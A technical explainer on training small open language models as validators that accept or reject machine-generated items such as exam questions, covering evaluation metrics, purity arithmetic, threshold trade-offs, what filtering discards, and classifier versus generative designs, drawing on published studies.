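# Fine-Tuning a Small Open Model as a Task-Specific Validator, and Whether It Can Beat Proprietary Models

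## What is a task-specific validator?

A task-specific validator is a language model trained on labelled examples to make one narrow judgement about text, such as whether an exam question has an answer or whether a claim follows from the document it cites. It accepts or rejects each item, usually with a probability. Developers mostly use validators to sort text written by other models, because there is too much of it for people to read. Much of the interest in validators comes from the claim that a small model trained for one judgement can make it better than the large commercial models that people would otherwise pay to use.

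A university can have a language model write several thousand practice questions from its lecture notes, but some will be useless because none of the four options is right, two are right, or the question refers to a diagram the student cannot see. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) reports that instructors in data science courses typically had to request at least 15 questions to get five good ones, and that some of the failures had no correct option. In *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), an automatic check classed 44% of an early batch of questions built from UK government health guidance as invalid. That fell to about 8% after the team improved its prompts and moved to a newer model. At 8%, a bank of 5,000 questions would still hold about 400 suspect ones, and a second model has to decide which questions to keep.

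A task-specific validator is a model trained to decide whether a question is valid. The model that writes the questions is the generator. The validator learns from questions that a labeller has already marked valid or invalid, and the labeller can be a lecturer, a crowd worker or another language model. A general model that is given instructions for judging, rather than trained for it, is a prompted judge. *QuArch* (2025), a set of test questions on computer architecture, was built partly with prompted judges. One prompt told a model that it was an expert in the field and asked whether it would need more context to answer, and another asked whether exactly one option was correct. Humans then read the questions that passed.

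An open model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and train further. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights and normally sells access to the model. "Small" here means up to about 8 billion weights, or parameters. Both open and proprietary models can be used with only a prompt or trained for a specific task. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) prompts an open 8-billion-parameter Llama model to act as a judge, with no training for the job, and some companies sell further training of their proprietary models. A small trained validator that beats a large prompted judge may therefore win because of the training alone.

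### Judges, reward models and exact checkers

Singh, Kanade and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical study of validating synthetic data for formula generation*, define a validator as a function that takes an item with its context and returns true or false. They used GPT-4 to check whether 7,833 machine-written descriptions of spreadsheet formulas matched their formulas. When asked directly, GPT-4 accepted 5,246 descriptions. When it had to write a Python program from each description, and a computer compared the program's output with the formula's, 4,095 passed. When it had to work out the output values itself, 2,266 passed. These are all prompted judges in this report's terms, but the differences suggest that trained validators also need a specified test, because "is this description accurate?" doesn't define the task on its own.

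In *Finetuning LLM Judges for Evaluation*, the newsletter writer cameronrwolfe explains that a general-purpose judge usually grades a single response, often from 1 to 5, or picks the better of two, and that its criterion can change with every prompt. A task-specific validator learns a fixed criterion from its training labels, so changing the criterion generally requires new labels.

A reward model gives each output a numerical score, which developers use to rank several outputs or to train a generator to produce higher-scoring ones. The scores may be meaningful only relative to each other, so a reward model can rank two bad exam questions correctly without showing that both should be rejected.

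There is little reason to train a model to check answers that a program can check exactly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* uses string matching for some question sets, software that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions for others, and test cases for code. It uses a Llama judge for the remaining sets, which cover trivia, medicine, graduate-level science and other subjects. Validators are suited to these remaining sets because a right answer can take many forms.

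### The first trained critics

Two papers from October 2021 established this approach. One of them, *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021), used GPT-3 to write 6.46 million statements of everyday cause and effect, such as that someone who starts running gets in shape. Human raters accepted 78.5% of a sample. The team then collected human judgements on 10,000 statements and used 8,000 of them to train a "critic" to predict whether a person would accept a statement. The critic was a RoBERTa-Large classifier with roughly 355 million parameters. At its strictest setting, it kept 2.5 million statements, of which raters accepted 96.4%.

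The critic learned to do more than spot clumsy wording. In one typical item it rejected, X cannot find his shirt and, as a result, is wearing a shirt. Each half is fine on its own. A version of the critic that could not relate the two halves reached an average precision (a measure of how well it ranks good items above bad ones) of 87, compared with 94 for the full version.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a "verifier" to get better answers from a generator. They sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, labelled each solution by whether its final number was right, and trained the verifier to predict the label. On new problems, the generator produced 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. This improved results about as much as making the generator thirty times larger would have, but it didn't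 help when there were few training problems. A small verifier with a large generator did much better than a large verifier with a small generator, so the team suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues. Performance began to fall with more than 400 candidates per problem, apparently because the search turned up wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

In this second case, a program labelled the training data, and it marked solutions as correct even when they reached the right number by flawed reasoning.

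### Is checking easier than generating?

Cobbe and colleagues assumed that verification is generally simpler than generation. There are decent reasons to think so. Multiplying two primes to check a factorisation is easy, while finding the factors may be very hard. People recognise names they cannot recall. A validator only has to choose between two outputs, while a generator has to get a whole sequence of words right.

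*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) provides good experimental evidence that models learn to check facts before they learn to produce them. The team trained open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences stating 150 invented facts about made-up entities, such as a cure for a non-existent disease. Every model family learned to confirm a fact and reject a false variant before it learned to produce the fact, and the ability to check survived later training on other material better. When the team changed a fact and trained on the new version, the models stopped producing the old answer but still confirmed both the old and the new one. A factual validator could therefore pass outdated claims.

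Other evidence of a gap is weaker than it looks. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, answered 20% of a sample of very hard questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a coin toss gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right. If the other models' answers were correct about as rarely as o3's own, rejecting every answer would have scored around 80%. Davidson and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting correct and incorrect candidates equally, so that accepting or rejecting everything scores 50%.

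Language models can't be assumed to find checking easy, because they sometimes contradict their own answers. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7+8, but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured such contradictions in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*. They defined generator-validator consistency as the share of cases in which a model's verdict on its own answer agrees with what it was trying to produce. If models were only asked for right answers, one that approved everything would score perfectly, so on some tasks the researchers also asked for deliberately wrong answers, and on others they shuffled the options. This made chance 50%. GPT-4 scored 76%, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, scored 60%. GPT-4's score ranged from 95% on trivia to 52% on a task with conflicting instructions. An inconsistency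 shows that one of the two responses is wrong but not which one, and consistent responses can both be wrong.

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It takes many candidate answers, not only the one a model gives, and correlates the model's odds of producing each with its odds of endorsing it. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, gave "fruit" as its most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" but replied "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The correlation was 0.76 on such category questions and 0.58 on a synonym task. Training the model to rank answers the same way when producing and endorsing them raised the category correlation to 0.94. It also made the model slightly worse at separating true from false categories (from 97.0 to 93.5 out of 100), so consistency is a poor substitute for accuracy as a training goal.

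Part of the mismatch is harmless. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are equally correct, but one is far commoner, and a generator will favour it. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, derive what an ideally consistent model would do instead:

p_V / (1 − p_V) = (p_G / p_G′) · r

Here p_V is the probability of endorsing an answer, p_G the probability of producing it when asked for a correct answer, and p_G′ the probability of producing it when asked for an incorrect one. The factor r compares how readily the answer comes up in each case, and they approximate it as 1. If a model names oganesson once in a thousand times when asked for a noble gas, and once in a hundred thousand when asked for something that is not a noble gas, the odds of endorsement should be 100 to 1, even though the model almost never gives that answer. A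 low generation probability is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong, so a validator has to use other evidence.

Some contrary results hold even after that correction. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On 10 of them, at least one model was better than the humans at writing a response but worse at picking the right response from a list. GPT-4 chose the correct summary of an article every time when the alternatives were off topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Because the comparison is with humans, it does not show that choosing was harder than writing for the models. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a finding that comes closer to showing this. On software tests, models were better at writing the assertion that decides whether a program is correct than at telling which assertions were right.

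How hard an item is to check also depends on what generated it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both generators and prompted judges on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. Judges recognised correct answers more reliably on easy problems. How well they caught wrong answers depended mainly on the generator, because stronger generators made errors that were harder to detect. A validator that does well on a weak generator's mistakes may therefore do worse after the generator is upgraded.

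For anyone considering training a validator, probably the most useful finding is that training the smallest models to solve problems did not teach them to check solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions, then had them judge another model's solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 45.6% accuracy and reached 46.0% after training to solve, compared with 62.3% after training to judge. The 3-billion model fell from 59.8% to 55.2% after training to solve, but rose to 65.7% after training to judge. The 7-billion model started at 64.5% and improved almost equally with either kind of training, reaching 68.8% after training to solve and 69.5% after training to judge.

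### Measuring a validator

Suppose a validator has judged 100 exam questions, and careful experts have settled which are valid.

| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator accepts | 70 | 6 | 76 |
| Validator rejects | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these four counts. The last column gives the score of a rule that accepts every question.

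| Measure | Meaning | This validator | Accept all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of verdicts that are right | 84/100 = 84% | 80% |
| Precision, or purity | share of accepted items that are valid | 70/76 = 92% | 80% |
| Recall | share of valid items accepted | 70/80 = 88% | 100% |
| False-accept rate | share of invalid items accepted | 6/20 = 30% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of invalid items rejected | 79% | 50% |
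| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Macro-F1 | average of the F1 for valid and the F1 for invalid items | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement with the experts beyond chance | 0.53 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | the same idea, with a different estimate of chance | 0.54 | −0.11 |

Accuracy and F1 barely separate the validator from a rule that accepts every question, because most of the questions are valid. Macro-F1 separates them more clearly because half of it comes from the F1 on invalid questions, where the validator scores only 0.64. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends balanced accuracy for the same reason. Some studies treat errors as the positive class, so precision and recall describe the validator's rejections instead of its acceptances. Measured that way, this validator has a precision of 58% (14 of its 24 rejections were correct) and a recall of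 70%.

The most precise validator that Nie and colleagues built combined several prompts to two proprietary models. On 500 answers, it had an accuracy of 85.4% and a precision of 40%. Their published percentages imply that 65 of the answers were correct, and that the validator accepted 16 of them and 24 wrong ones. Rejecting all 500 answers would have been more accurate, at 87%.

Cohen's kappa handles this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each says "valid". In the example, the observed agreement is 0.84 and the chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.24 = 0.656, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha pools the raters' labels before estimating chance agreement, and also works with more than two raters, missing labels and graded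 scales.

Both statistics also apply to the experts, whose verdicts are less reliable than they appear in the table. Two specialists who reviewed 150 of the health questions in *Healthy LLMs?* agreed on 81% of them, but their kappa was only 0.39 because chance would have produced agreement on about 69%. They found it hard to say how much ambiguity a valid question may contain. If the specialists differ that much, a validator's score against either one partly reflects how well it matches that person's habits.

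A validator is well calibrated if about 90% of the items to which it gives a 90% probability of being valid are in fact valid, and likewise for other probabilities. With an open model, developers can compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. Suppose the validator gave the 76 accepted questions above an average probability of 0.97 and the 24 rejected ones an average of 0.10, when 92% of the accepted questions and 42% of the rejected ones were valid. Weighting the gap between probability and actual rate by each group's share of the questions gives a calibration error of about 0.11. Most of that error comes from the rejected questions, whose probabilities were far too low.

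Usable probabilities let the operator choose how strict a validator should be. West and colleagues' critic assigned a confidence to every statement, and they produced a series of smaller and cleaner datasets by moving the cutoff. Nie and colleagues could not adjust their prompted validators this way. They tried to make their o3 validator stricter by increasing the rounds of checking from three to five, but precision fell from 31% to 26% and recall from 34% to 25%.

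## How accurate must a validator be to improve the data it filters?

A validator raises the share of valid items in a dataset whenever it accepts valid items at a higher rate than invalid ones. This condition is easy to meet, but meeting it doesn't by itself make filtering worthwhile, because nearly every validator also rejects some valid items. The result of filtering depends on three numbers: v, the share of items that are valid before filtering; a, the share of valid items that the validator accepts (its recall); and b, the share of invalid items that it accepts (its false-accept rate).

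### From error rates to purity

Out of N items, the validator keeps N·v·a valid ones and N·(1 − v)·b invalid ones. Dividing the valid items kept by all the items kept gives

purity = v·a / (v·a + (1 − v)·b)

Suppose a validator keeps 90% of valid exam questions (a = 0.9) and 20% of invalid ones (b = 0.2), and a generator has written 10,000 questions. If 70% of them are valid, the validator discards 700 valid questions and 2,400 invalid ones. Of the 6,900 it keeps, 91.3% are valid. If 95% are valid to begin with, the validator discards 950 valid questions and only 400 invalid ones. Of the 8,650 it keeps, 98.8% are valid. At these rates, the validator discards more valid questions than invalid ones once about 89% of the pool is valid.

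That can still be a sensible trade, because a lecturer can easily generate more questions, while a question with no right answer wastes the time of every student who attempts it. It probably isn't sensible where good items are expensive or rare.

The formula is easier to use when written as odds:

odds of validity after filtering = v/(1 − v) × a/b

Here a/b is 4.5, so filtering a pool with odds of 7 to 3 gives odds of 10.5 to 1. To reach 99% purity, or odds of 99 to 1, a validator that accepts 90% of valid items could accept only about 2% of invalid ones if the pool starts out 70% valid, but 17% if it starts out 95% valid. A better generator therefore lets a less accurate validator reach the same purity, although Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators also make errors that are harder to catch.

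Some filters do reach high ratios. *VisionFoundry* (2026) describes a filter for machine-made images paired with statements about them. Checked against manual labels, it accepted 90.8% of the correct items and 3.2% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 28. At those rates, filtering would raise a pool from 70% valid to 98.5% valid.

### Setting the threshold

Moving the acceptance threshold changes a and b together. The table assumes that a validator's scores for valid and invalid items follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the rates of 0.9 and 0.2. Each pool holds 10,000 items.

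| Valid items accepted | Invalid items accepted | Kept from a 70% valid pool | Purity | Kept from a 95% valid pool | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 47% | 8,270 | 83.0% | 9,545 | 97.5% |
| 90% | 20% | 6,900 | 91.3% | 8,650 | 98.8% |
| 70% | 5.5% | 5,065 | 96.7% | 6,678 | 99.6% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 3,551 | 98.6% | 4,759 | 99.8% |

Each stricter setting removes fewer bad questions for every good one lost. In the 70% pool, moving from the first row to the second discards 810 bad questions and 560 good ones, while moving from the third to the fourth discards 114 bad questions and 1,400 good ones.

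West and colleagues' critic shows the same trade-off in practice. The size and purity of its strictest dataset imply that it accepted about 48% of the valid statements and 6% of the invalid ones, so it discarded roughly two valid statements for every invalid one. The team had millions of statements, so it could lose that many and still have enough.

The starting share v can also fall as a collection grows. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI to discover new knowledge, points out that if the false-accept rate stays fixed, invalid items can enter the collection faster than new valid ones. Once a generator has written most of the obvious questions on a topic, it will produce fewer that are both valid and new. If only 10% of its output is both, a validator with rates of 0.9 and 0.2 adds two invalid questions for every new valid one.

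### How much impurity can a trained model tolerate?

If the filtered data will train another model, some wrong items may do little harm. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how many in a simplified case. A generator assigns each data point to one of two classes and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier accepts correct labels at rate φ and wrong labels at rate ψ, and a simple linear classifier then trains on what is left. As the amount of data grows without limit, the classifier matches the best possible one if

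p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the two classes the wrong way round if p is above that value. Since p is 1 − v, φ is a and ψ is b, the condition can be rearranged to v·a > (1 − v)·b, which simply means a purity above 50%. A validator with rates of 0.9 and 0.2 would be good enough even if 81% of the generator's labels were wrong.

Relying on that number would be unwise because the result assumes unlimited data and a verifier that treats each item independently, with the same error rates for both classes. Real errors often have a pattern, and more data then reinforces them. For validators used as a training reward, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) similarly distinguishes random flips from wrong verdicts that follow the model's own errors. Even in Feng and colleagues' simulations, which used limited data, a weak verifier gave its best results with around 10,000 selected examples and did worse with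 more.

Their other experiments are more encouraging. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples to compute eigenvalues, which are standard quantities calculated from a grid of numbers, and used its answers to train new models. A model trained on ten million unfiltered generated examples was worse than the original. Filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. When the verifier accepted all the correct answers, rejecting roughly half of the wrong ones was enough for the new model to outperform the original.

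They also found that a more capable model may be no better as a filter. In a test on news summaries, a fine-tuned Llama-3 model wrote better summaries than the Llama-2 generator, but using it to select training data worked about as well as random selection. Llama-2's selection from its own output worked better, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. The test selected the summaries that were most predictable to each model, a cruder criterion than a trained validator's judgement. Still, the result is a good reason to measure a and b on the actual generator's output before a full filtering run.

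### Does filtering help the model trained on the data?

Singh and colleagues tested this with their formulas from public Excel workbooks. They fine-tuned four models to write a formula from its description, first on all the descriptions and then only on those that passed each of GPT-4's three checks. They tested the models on 139 real spreadsheet problems from Stack Overflow. The scores below are the percentage chance that at least one of five attempts worked.

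| Training data | Examples | Phi-2 (2B) | Mistral (7B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 30 | 36 |
| All descriptions | 7,833 | 8 | 16 | 29 | 32 |
| Accepted by working out the output values | 2,266 | 6 | 17 | 28 | 35 |
| Accepted by writing a Python program | 4,095 | 10 | 14 | 30 | 41 |
| Accepted by direct judgement | 5,246 | 9 | 14 | 30 | 40 |
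| Accepted by all three checks | 1,607 | 6 | 13 | 27 | 34 |

GPT-4 showed the clearest gain. Training on the raw data made it worse than no training, while training on the set checked with Python improved it and took 23% less time. Most of the other differences are too small to mean much, because one percentage point is little more than one problem. Mistral did worse on two of the three validated sets than on the raw data. Requiring all three checks to agree gave disappointing results for every model, probably because it left so few examples.

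In a second, more persuasive comparison, Singh and colleagues cut each accepted set down to 2,266 examples and compared it with the full, always larger set that the same check had rejected. The accepted examples gave better results in 11 of 12 pairings and tied in the other. With the Python check, GPT-3.5 scored 31% after training on accepted examples and 24% after training on rejected ones. Part of that difference may come from difficulty, because the checks tended to reject the more complex formulas. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the rejected descriptions were wrong.

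A small judge can filter data at a much larger scale. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned web documents into more than a billion instruction-answer pairs. They scored the pairs with Flow Judge, an open model of 3.8 billion parameters that they used without further training, and kept those that scored at least 4 out of 5. They then trained models of 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on the pairs they kept.

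GPT-4 Turbo preferred the answers of the model trained on judged data over those of the model trained on unjudged data 61.4% of the time on a corpus of 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read), but only 46.5% of the time on a corpus of 23 billion. Accuracy on a set of mostly factual questions barely changed on the larger corpus (33.3% to 33.0%) and rose slightly on the smaller (30.1% to 31.7%). Patel and colleagues conclude that judging helps overall, which seems fair for open-ended answers on the larger corpus and doubtful elsewhere. They also gave every model the same number of training tokens, so the experiment didn't test a usual drawback of filtering, that it leaves less data.

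The purity formula suggests that filtering should matter most when many items are bad, and *Terminal-Universe* (2026) partly supports this. It trained AI agents on recorded attempts at command-line tasks, with and without the attempts that a verifier had rejected. On the easier set, where 72% of the attempts had passed, filtering changed the score from 56.0 to 56.4. On the harder set, where about half had passed, filtering raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4 with half the data, though the reported uncertainties were two to three points. In *$S^3$-R1* (2026), a model that learned to search for answers also did worse when its synthetic training questions had not been verified.

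The best evidence that filtering may not help comes from *OpenThoughts* (2025), in which Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on training data for reasoning models. For each data strategy, they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. They tried many ways of verifying and filtering the answers, including model judges and majority votes, but none gave a significant improvement. A strong reasoning model had written the answers, so there may have been too few bad ones for filtering to matter. A long solution with a wrong final answer may also still teach something useful.

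### What a filter throws away

The purity formula does not distinguish between valid items, but validators often reject a larger share of the hard or unusual ones. Suppose that a fifth of the valid questions are hard, and that a validator accepts 66% of those and 96% of the rest. It still accepts 90% of valid questions overall, but the hard share of valid questions falls from 20% before filtering to under 15% after, a change that neither purity nor recall measures.

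The formula study found this kind of narrowing. The original formulas used 122 different spreadsheet functions, compared with 109 in the set accepted by direct judgement, 95 in the set accepted by the Python check and 71 in the set accepted by the output check. The accepted formulas were also shorter and less deeply nested. The checks were limited because GPT-4 struggled to work out numerical results and some spreadsheet functions have no easy equivalent in Python.

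The damage was smaller than one might expect. The problems that models solved after training on validated data generally needed more function calls than the problems they solved after training on all the data. Each model also used one to three functions that it had not used before fine-tuning and that the filter had removed from its training data. Singh and colleagues think the models remembered these functions from their original training. If so, a model could not recover filtered-out material in this way unless it had seen that material before.

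Even a filter that makes no mistakes can narrow a dataset. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a widely used set of mathematics solutions whose makers had kept only those with correct answers. The generator rarely solved the hardest problems, so more than half of them were missing from the set, and their solutions made up only 10.5% of it. With enough attempts, models could solve more than 99% of the problems in a similar set, which suggests giving hard problems more attempts instead of relaxing the filter.

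The effect of removing hard examples depends partly on how much data there is. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves, for a simplified learning problem, that keeping the hard examples is best when data is plentiful and keeping the easy ones is best when it is scarce. A validator that removes hard examples could therefore harm a large project even if it is harmless in a small one.

The effect can also build up if the generator is retrained on its own filtered output. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed this for linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Their verifier accepts a data point if it lies close enough to the verifier's own estimate of the line. The first rounds can improve the model, because filtering removes noise. But with enough data in each round, the gap between the model and the verifier's estimate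 shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round, so the model ends up with the verifier's errors too, and sooner if the verifier is stricter.

They saw a similar pattern when they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on the best tenth of its own output. Quality improved quickly and then levelled off, partly because the verifier rejected more of the digit styles that were hard to generate. With weaker verifiers, quality stopped improving sooner or declined.

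Yi and colleagues selected the best tenth separately for each digit, because easily drawn digits would otherwise have crowded out the rest. *Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (2025) reports the same problem with a single cutoff for all classes, and better data from selecting within each class. For exam questions, the equivalent would be a separate threshold for each topic and difficulty level, which requires someone to look at what the validator rejects. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes this easier by saving every rejected item with the reason.

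Rejected items can sometimes be repaired. In *Better Datasets Start From RefineLab*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) estimate the improvement and cost of several possible edits to each question, such as rewriting the incorrect answer options or creating variants on a neglected topic. They then choose the combination with the largest total improvement within a fixed budget. Repair preserves more of the original variety than discarding items, but the model that makes the edits can introduce new errors.

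### Filtering without a validator

Developers who have some trustworthy real data can let the training process choose among synthetic items. Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, call their version FROST. Every training example produces a gradient, which determines how training on that example would change the model's weights. FROST keeps a running average of the gradients from real examples and compares each synthetic example's gradient with it:

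expected fall in error on real data ≈ step size × (average real gradient · synthetic gradient)

The dot stands for an inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A positive score suggests that learning from the synthetic example would also help on real data.

Single scores are noisy, so FROST first averages them over a batch and compares the result with recent batches. It keeps the whole batch if the average falls within a moderate range, and otherwise removes individual examples with unusually low or high scores. An image test supports having an upper limit, since the highest-scoring batches gave a quick early gain followed by less stable training. In a test on database queries, discarding whole batches outside the range removed 80% of the synthetic data and gave worse results than the full method.

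In that test, Wu and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to turn questions into queries, using 8,659 human-made examples and 34,636 synthetic ones. The model answered 57.1% of test questions correctly when trained on the human-made examples alone, 64.8% when all the synthetic examples were added, and 65.7% when FROST removed a fifth of the synthetic examples. Removing a random fifth instead gave 64.1%. Most of the improvement, 7.7 of 8.6 percentage points, came from adding the synthetic data.

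Filtering mattered more in an advertising system, where the synthetic examples were based on guesses about which advert had led to a purchase. Adding all of them increased prediction error by 0.211%, while adding only those that FROST kept reduced it by 0.096%, a reduction considered large in that industry.

FROST measures whether an example helps a particular model at a particular point in its training, not whether the example is valid, so it can score a flawed example above a correct one. The method suits people filtering training data, but a lecturer who needs to know whether a question has exactly one right answer would still need a validator.

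## How is a small open model trained to be a validator?

A developer starts with an open model that can already read text and adjusts its weights until its verdicts match a set of labels. The training run can take little compute. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) spent about 20 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) training a validator that decides whether an answer agrees with a reference answer. A two-hour version did about as well on multiple-choice and mathematics questions. Most of the work is defining the task and preparing the labels beforehand, then choosing a threshold and checking the probabilities afterward.

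### Preparing the data

The first step is to write a specific criterion. "Exactly one option is correct, and the question includes everything a student needs to find it" is better than "Is this a good exam question?", which is too vague, and its two halves can be labelled separately. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judged each response against one written criterion at a time. When they checked a sample of GPT-4o's labels by hand, they agreed with about 91% of them, and most disagreements concerned soft qualities such as completeness and clarity. If the labels already exist, the criterion should match the instructions the labellers were given. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, based their criteria on those instructions where they could find them.

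The next step is to sample items from the generator whose output the validator will check. Xie and colleagues trained a classifier on reference answers and responses from one Qwen model. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.835 on new items of the same kind, but 0.741 on a set with responses from two other model families. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues saw much smaller losses, usually under one percentage point, when they left a model's answers out of the training data. Their validator could compare each answer with a reference, so it probably mattered less which model wrote the answer.

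The format of the training answers also matters. On free-form answers to reading questions, their validator scored 91.6% when trained on free-form answers and 84.3% when trained on answers that ended in a fixed phrase. A developer who expects to change generators could sample training answers from several, as Xu and colleagues did with 12.

A random sample from a good generator contains few invalid items. If 8% of questions are invalid, labeling 1,000 yields only about 80 invalid examples. To find more of them, Andrei (2024), in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge with Synthetic Data*, a post from the evaluation company Atla, recommends concentrating on items that several model judges disagree about. This makes the labels more informative, but the share of invalid items in the training data then differs from the share in the real pool, which affects the validator's probabilities.

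The next step is to label the items. Labels from a model are very cheap. Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 for GPT-4o to make 3,766 judgements on 500 responses. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a large open model label about a million answers, and people who checked a sample agreed with 97.5% of its labels. That task was fairly objective, though, and a validator can learn its labeller's mistakes along with the criterion. Andrei recommends that people supply at least 60% of preference labels, but the post cites no experiment to support that figure.

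Finally, the developer divides the items into a training set, a development set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final measurement. Items from the same source have to stay in the same set. Suppose a generator writes five questions from one paragraph of lecture notes, and the developer paraphrases each of them to get more training data. If one version of a question is in the training set and another is in the test set, the validator can score well just by recognising the question. Splitting by paragraph before paraphrasing prevents this. Xie and colleagues split one of their datasets by question, with 417 for training, 104 for development and 521 for testing, so all four responses to a question were in the same set.

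### Three kinds of output

A validator's verdict can come from a classification layer, from the probability of the word "yes", or from the end of a written critique.

The classification layer is the oldest design, and West and colleagues' critic used it. It usually sits on an encoder, a model that reads a whole passage at once and turns it into a list of numbers, h. The layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers and converts it into a probability that the item is valid:

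p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts w, b and usually the encoder itself to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the training items:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for an item labelled valid and 0 for one labelled invalid. For a valid item, the loss is 0.11 if p is 0.9, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 4.6 if p is 0.01. Items for which the model confidently predicts the opposite of the label therefore have the most influence on training, even when the label is wrong.

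The second design uses a generative model, which writes text one token at a time. The developer asks whether the item meets the criterion and reads off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token:

p = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = σ(log P(Yes) − log P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02, with the rest spread over other words, p is 0.75. *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026) points out that a generative model that writes its answer may write something that matches none of the allowed classes, whereas an encoder always returns one of them. Reading the probabilities instead of a written answer also avoids this problem.

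In the third design, the model writes a critique and then a verdict. The critique gives a human reviewer something to check, and may help when the validator needs to reason through a problem before judging it. But this design is much slower. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, allows 10 tokens for a quick verdict and 8,192 for a reasoned one. The probability of the final word is also a less useful measure of confidence, because the critique has usually already determined the verdict. A developer can instead sample several critiques and use the share that accept the item, but this takes several times as much compute.

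Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that prompted Qwen and Gemma judges were no more accurate when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Those judges only had to compare an answer with a reference, so the result may not apply to a validator that must solve an exam question itself.

The same team trained a 210-million-parameter encoder and a 0.6-billion-parameter generative Qwen model on the same labels with the same amount of computation. The encoder was more accurate on 12 of 15 tasks, including MMLU, a broad knowledge test (98.5% vs. 94.3%). It was less accurate on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic (88.2% vs. 90.5%). The equal budget probably favoured the encoder, since a larger model processes fewer training examples with the same computation.

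Developers can also put a classification layer on a generative model. Xie and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 models on responses to science questions, using GPT-4o's labels as the reference. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a linear layer on its internal representation of the last token. The table gives macro-F1 before and after they fine-tuned the language model itself.

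| Model size | Written verdict | Yes/no probability | Classification layer | Written verdict, fine-tuned | Yes/no probability, fine-tuned | Classification layer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 1.7B | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 4B | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

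The first three result columns are not a fair comparison, because only the classification layer had learned from labels. They do show that even small models represent information about the right verdict that their answers don't reflect. The fine-tuned columns are a fairer comparison, but each fine-tuning example required verdicts on a whole list of criteria, while the test required one verdict at a time. On the team's other dataset, where every list had the same form, the fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model did better with a written verdict (0.90 weighted accuracy) than with a classification layer (0.85).

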